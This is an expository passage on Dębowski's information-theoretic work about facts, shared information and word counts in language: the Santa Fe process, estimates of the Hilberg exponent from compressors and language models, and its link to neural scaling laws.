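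Dębowski points out that the 2011 statement about facts and words doesn't follow from the separate theorems linking facts to shared information and shared information to words. A power law for facts at all large lengths guaranteed a power law for E(n) only at infinitely many lengths, while the theorem about words required one at all large lengths, so he had to prove the full statement separately. The 2018 version uses upper limits throughout, so the full statement follows from its two inequalities. It also drops the finite-energy condition, adds the algorithmic version, and replaces the grammar with PPM, which a computer can run in almost linear time. However, its words are overlapping strings of a fixed length, which look less like ordinary words than the grammar's symbols do.

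In 2021 Dębowski replaced the number of words with an estimate of how many hidden states a source would need to produce the text. He used sources in which the current state and the emitted letter determine the next state. If such a source is ergodic and has finitely many states, the estimate converges to the true number of states, and the algorithmic information shared by two blocks has exponent zero. A further argument extends this to all stationary finite-state sources. So none of them is perigraphic, even if its probabilities are uncomputable. This had been an open problem.

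The 2021 paper also shows that the inequalities can be equalities. An Oracle process emits an address one symbol at a time. Each symbol is a random binary digit with probability θ and otherwise a 2, which ends the address. The process then emits the value of the fact at that address. The exponents for facts, shared algorithmic information and estimated states are all 1/(1 − log₂ θ), or 1/2 when θ = 1/2. The state estimate requires an exhaustive search, so it is useful for proofs but not for measurements.

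In the 2022 version, Dębowski replaces stationarity with the assumption that complexity doesn't decrease over time, meaning that the second block of n letters is on average at least as complex as the first. The information the blocks share is then at least twice the complexity of the first block, minus the complexity of both together, which is enough for the telescoping argument. He also assumes that complexity per letter tends to a limit, that entropy doesn't fall short of this rate by a power of n, and that texts don't compress to almost nothing. The words are substrings whose length is an estimate of the source's Markov order. No program can compute this estimate exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. For texts of moderate size, it is usually less than the length of an average word.

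Dębowski still considers the right definition of a word an open problem. He wants a word count that has shared information as a lower bound, stays bounded for Markov sources, can be computed in nearly linear time, and resembles the count of ordinary written words. PPM's fixed-length strings do not meet the last requirement.

### Averages and individual texts

The chain of inequalities compares averages, which can hide differences between texts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a source prints random letters forever or a coded Santa Fe text. The average number of PPM words then grows as a power of n, although the random-letter texts have hardly any. In 2018 Dębowski asked whether the chain also holds almost surely, that is, with probability 1 for the exponents of an individual text. He had already proved that the exponent of a nonnegative count in a single text almost surely doesn't exceed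 the exponent of its average. The exponent for the number of facts in a text therefore almost surely can't exceed the exponent for the average number of words plus the PPM order, but it might exceed the exponent for the number of words in that text.

In 2021, Dębowski settled part of the question with an inequality that holds almost surely. If a reader can recover the same run of facts from each of two adjacent blocks, the blocks share at least about as much algorithmic information as the run contains. Under mild conditions, the average number of facts grows with the same exponent whether a reader must be able to recover them from both blocks or only one. His inequality between shared information and hidden states still applied only to averages.

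The 2022 paper bounds shared information by words for every individual string, but Dębowski averages this bound before linking it to facts. Neither paper proves the almost-sure chain with PPM words that he proposed in 2018.

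## What the evidence says about knowledge in language

Nobody knows how to count the independent facts in a real text. The theorem's other two quantities are easier to study, because a computer can count PPM words exactly and researchers can estimate how much information two stretches of text share. Both seem to grow as powers of the text's length, which is consistent with the number of facts growing that way too but doesn't establish it.

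### Shakespeare's plays

In 2018 Dębowski counted the PPM words in samples of increasing length from 35 Shakespeare plays, then repeated the count after putting the text's characters in random order. In the plays, the count followed a stepwise power law. The steps occur because the PPM order is a whole number, and whenever it rises by one, the count switches to longer substrings and jumps. In the shuffled text, where the characters are independent of each other, the exponent is zero.

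This contrast led him to suppose that natural language is perigraphic, meaning that the number of algorithmic facts a text reveals grows as a power of its length. But the theorem only supports inference from facts to words, not the reverse. Dębowski calls his step a "weak inductive inference" and adds that no amount of data on PPM words could turn it into a deduction.

The shuffled text is also a weak baseline, because shuffling characters destroys the words along with everything else. The comparison therefore doesn't distinguish Shakespeare from, say, English words in random order. And the growth could still level off beyond the length of the plays, as it would for a Markov source of high enough order.

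Shared information is a stricter test of the perigraphic hypothesis than the number of PPM words, because it lies between facts and words in the theorem's chain of inequalities. If the Hilberg exponent of shared information were zero, language could not be perigraphic, however many PPM words it had.

### How fast shared information grows

The number of bits a compressor saves by compressing two neighbouring blocks of length n together, rather than separately, estimates the information they share, E(n). If the compressor's rate tends to the entropy rate for every stationary source, the average saving is at least E(n) at infinitely many lengths. So if the average saving and E(n) both follow power laws at all large lengths, the exponent for the saving is at least the Hilberg exponent.

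Dębowski's first upper bound on the exponent was 0.94. He got it from ten English texts with the Lempel-Ziv code, which replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. This bound is nearly uninformative because Lempel-Ziv saves an amount proportional to n/log n even for n independent random symbols, so an exponent close to 1 is compatible with a text whose parts share no information.

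Dębowski (2013), in *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture*, therefore used a compressor that mixes Markov models of different orders and relies on the higher orders only once it has enough data for them. For a Markov source, its saving grows only logarithmically. On *Gulliver's Travels* it gave an exponent of 0.83, against 0.89 for Lempel-Ziv. The two halves of the first 524,288 characters shared about 82,000 bits by this measure and 142,000 by Lempel-Ziv. He concluded that the source is not a Markov chain, but a text of this length can't prove that, because the Markov bound is too loose even for k = 4.

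He also started the compressor with string frequencies from Casanova's memoirs. This helped with short blocks, but the advantage had almost gone by half a million characters. When the compressor used only Casanova's frequencies and learned nothing from Swift, the measured saving stayed below one bit at every length. The growth in the other runs therefore came from what the compressor learned from the text it was compressing.

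The usual figure of 0.8 comes from much larger samples. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, compressed 20 corpora of up to 7.8 gigabytes in English, French, Russian, Korean, Chinese and Japanese with a standard PPM program. They fitted the number of bits per character to the curve

r(n) = h + A·n^(β−1),

and β averaged 0.77, with little variation between corpora. They took this as a sign that all languages are equally hard to learn. They also estimated an entropy rate of about 1.13 bits per character for English, well above the zero of Hilberg's original conjecture.

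However, that entropy estimate comes from a different curve, the exponential of h′ + A·n^(β−1), which fitted the data better and gave a β of about 0.88. For large n, this curve is close to a constant plus a power of n with the same exponent, β−1, so the better fit implies a Hilberg exponent of about 0.88 rather than 0.8.

Takahira and colleagues also found that shuffling the characters or words of the *Wall Street Journal* corpus visibly raised the estimated entropy rate. Shuffling its sentences or whole documents made little difference, because PPM predicts from short strings and most of these stay intact. So the PPM exponent mainly describes how a text's stock of short strings grows, and depends little on the order of its sentences or documents.

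Large language models can use far longer contexts. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, scored books published before 1919 and Wikipedia articles with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found power laws over thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). They think that compression overestimates the exponent and that their own estimators underestimate it. Lufkin and colleagues put that study's exponents between about 0.57 and 0.76. Their own estimates are 0.60 to 0.66 for historical books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents, with nearly identical curves from four different models. They measure how many bits earlier text saves in predicting later text. This number need not equal E(n) or bound it. If Chen and colleagues are right about both errors, the exponent lies between the language models' estimate of about 0.6 and the compressors' estimate of about 0.8.

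It is still unclear whether the growth follows a power law. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, counted repeated strings in novels and found that a power of log m often describes the growth of entropy with string length m at least as well as a power of m does. In her example, a novel of 586,533 characters, the logarithmic form explains more than 97% of the variance and the power law 90 to 96%. If the shared information also grew this way, the Hilberg exponent would be zero and language would not be perigraphic.

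Her result doesn't show this, though, because it concerns Rényi entropies. These give extra weight to frequent strings and can't exceed Shannon's entropy, so slow growth in them doesn't limit E(n). The strings in her example are also at most about 60 characters long, whereas Lufkin and colleagues measured contexts of many thousands.

### Facts about a world or the shapes of words

If the power law is real, one interpretation is that texts keep revealing new facts about a world, and that later passages share information with earlier ones because they describe the same world consistently. The Santa Fe process takes its vocabulary of knowledge and narration from this interpretation.

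A simpler explanation for the power-law growth of E(n) doesn't require the text to describe a world. Suppose a text is made by drawing words independently, according to Zipf's law, from a lexicon in which every spelling was chosen at random. This is a Santa Fe process in which K_i is the rank of the i-th word and Z_{K_i} is its spelling. A reader has to learn each spelling once and can recognise it afterwards, so E(n) grows as a power of n even though the text describes nothing. This doesn't happen with the typing monkey's text because the monkey has no fixed lexicon. Linguists have long held that the shapes of real words are largely arbitrary, so much of the information measured in real texts could be about spelling.

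Dębowski argued in 2026 that the two readings can both be true if the vocabulary and the more abstract knowledge in texts contain similar amounts of information. He suggested that a one-to-one correspondence between words and concepts might even be "the desired optimum". A measured exponent can't confirm that the amounts are similar, because the faster-growing of two kinds of shared information determines the exponent of their sum. The power law could come entirely from spelling, while information about the world grew only logarithmically.

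The language-model measurements give some reason to doubt that spelling accounts for all of the power law. The models had already learned to spell common words before they scored the test texts, so those spellings should contribute little to what the models gain from context, yet the power law remains. However, new names and rare words still have spellings to learn, and the models had also already learned many facts about the world.

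Lufkin and colleagues also varied the lengths of the earlier and later passages separately. They found that multiplying both by the same factor λ multiplies the shared information by about λ^β, and they attribute this to a generative process that has the same form at every scale. But a Santa Fe process with independent draws, which has no structure at any scale beyond its list, behaves the same way for long texts, because blocks of n and m statements share V(n) + V(m) − V(n + m) bits and V grows as a power.

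In the other test, they cut the earlier passage into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all of them except the last. Shuffling made the passage less useful for predicting what followed, and smaller chunks made it less useful still. In a Santa Fe process with independent draws, shuffling would make no difference, because the passage would still contain the same facts. The models' unfamiliarity with scrambled text may explain part of the effect, but the result still suggests that the order of a real text contains information that neither a list of facts nor a list of spellings would capture.

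### Are there such facts?

The facts in a Santa Fe process are binary, independent and permanent, and the text that describes them is stationary. Real knowledge fits some of these conditions better than others.

The restriction of facts to two values matters least, because a fact with eight equally likely values can count as three bits, and Dębowski's 2026 results don't require binary facts.

Independence is a more demanding condition, because much of what people know follows from other things they know. An encyclopedia may therefore contain far fewer independent facts than sentences. In his 2026 paper, Dębowski weakens the condition to require only that each fact add at least a fixed amount of surprise, however many earlier facts the reader knows. This weaker condition would fail if new facts became ever more predictable as knowledge accumulated.

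A power law in E(n) doesn't require the facts to be permanent, as the variant with flipping facts showed. Dębowski accepts in his 2022 paper that it is an open question whether human culture as a whole can describe "eternal and algorithmically random facts" at a power-law rate. He thinks the answer depends on how random cultural conventions are and, ultimately, on how much randomness the physical world contains.

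Stationarity holds only roughly. Compression rates in large corpora oscillate as topics change, so Takahira and colleagues shuffled the documents before fitting their curves, which raised the entropy estimate by about 1%. Different sources in the same language also had somewhat different entropy rates. The assumption is more accurate within single documents, where Lufkin and colleagues obtained almost the same curves a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Dębowski regards perfect stationarity as a way to remove small deviations from the general trend, and points out that the inequalities behind the 2022 theorem also apply to finite texts.

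No measurement so far rules out the possibility that real texts contain many words and few facts. In a Santa Fe process the numbers of facts and words are of similar order, but the theorem would also hold if the number of facts in natural language grew only logarithmically. Dębowski wrote in 2022 that this would be "extremely interesting", because language would then be much less complex than the growth of its vocabulary suggests. He finds the idea counterintuitive and thinks it needs more study.

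### Neural scaling laws

The process has a second use in machine learning. A language model's prediction error, the average number of bits it uses to encode each token of new text, can't fall below the entropy rate h. In practice the excess over h falls roughly as t^(−γ_T) with the number t of training tokens and as n^(−γ_N) with the number n of parameters. These power laws are called neural scaling laws.

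Marcus Hutter in 2021 and Eric Michaud and colleagues in 2023 explained neural scaling laws with a model that turned out to be the Santa Fe process. Suppose a learner has read t statements and remembers every fact in them. The number of distinct facts it has seen grows as t^β, with β = 1/α, so the chance that the next statement concerns a new fact is proportional to t^(β−1). Each new fact takes one bit to encode. With α = 2, about one statement in 145 contains a new fact after 10,000 statements, and about one in 290 after 40,000.

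If instead the learner has unlimited data but can store only n facts, it does best to keep the n most frequent. The others have a total probability proportional to n^(1−α), and every mention of one costs a bit. The exponents are therefore

γ_T = 1 − β and γ_N = α − 1 = (1 − β)/β.

Hutter derived the exponent for data and results on how much learning curves vary. Michaud and colleagues derived both exponents. Dębowski notes that they also independently gave the model a semantic interpretation like his.

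In 2026 Dębowski published a more general derivation in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It leads from Zipf's law to Heaps' law, from there to a form of Hilberg's hypothesis, and from that to neural scaling. The last step applies to arbitrary processes. If new text keeps bringing at least about t^(β−1) bits per token that a reader of the first t tokens could not have predicted, no training method can make the error fall faster than that. The equalities become ceilings:

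γ_T ≤ 1 − β and γ_N ≤ (1 − β)/β.

Only the step from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis needs a Santa Fe process. Dębowski assumes that one can relabel every token, without losing information, as a pair of a reference K and the item Z_K it refers to, and that the items are independent of the order in which the text mentions them. Then every new reference brings new information, so vocabulary growth implies entropy growth. He suspects that strong nonergodicity could replace this assumption. The step from Zipf's law to Heaps' law also has a weak point, because real words come in bursts, which may lower the rate at which new words appear.

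With β = 0.8, the ceilings are 0.2 for data and 0.25 for size. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size. These are below the ceilings but far from the values for a Santa Fe process with independent draws. Halving the excess error takes 32 times as much data at an exponent of 0.2, and about 1,500 times as much at 0.095. Part of the difference comes from how the exponents are defined, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws to the whole error without subtracting an entropy rate, which makes the exponents smaller.

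Hoffmann and colleagues included such a constant in 2022, and their fit gave exponents of about 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size. Both exceed the ceilings for β = 0.8. An exponent of 0.28 for data implies that β is at most 0.72, which excludes the compression figure but is consistent with the range of 0.56 to 0.66 that Lufkin and colleagues found. This evidence is suggestive at best, because estimates of the scaling exponents vary widely between studies and Dębowski defines the error for the hardest stretch of future text rather than an average one. The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of how much a model can store.

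Models also improve with more computation in training, but this is where the theory is weakest. Dębowski measures computation by how unpredictable the trained model is to someone who has the training data. By that measure, a training program without random choices uses no computation, however long it runs. He suggests borrowing from Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto, who in 2025 connected Hilberg's hypothesis with a version of Kolmogorov complexity that limits a program's running time. They are interested in agents that memorise patterns to save time. They use the Santa Fe process as an example but call it artificial.

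When the draws in a Santa Fe process are independent, two single statements share the same information however far apart they are (0.4 bits for α = 2), whereas in real text the information that two tokens share falls as a power of the distance between them. Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) use this decay and a form of Hilberg's hypothesis to predict scaling exponents from statistics of the text. Dębowski's derivation of neural scaling from Hilberg's hypothesis doesn't need the decay, but it yields only upper bounds, so the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues is easier to refute. The decay doesn't determine how the information shared by long blocks grows. Chen and colleagues constructed two families of distributions with the same decay between pairs of symbols, but the information shared by long blocks grows as a power of their length in one family and logarithmically in the other.

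Work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 found scaling laws in models trained on data without power laws. Scaling laws can therefore have causes other than power laws in the data, so a model that keeps improving with more text is not in itself evidence that the text describes an endless list of facts. The finding is consistent with Dębowski's derivation, in which power laws in the data limit how fast a model can improve.
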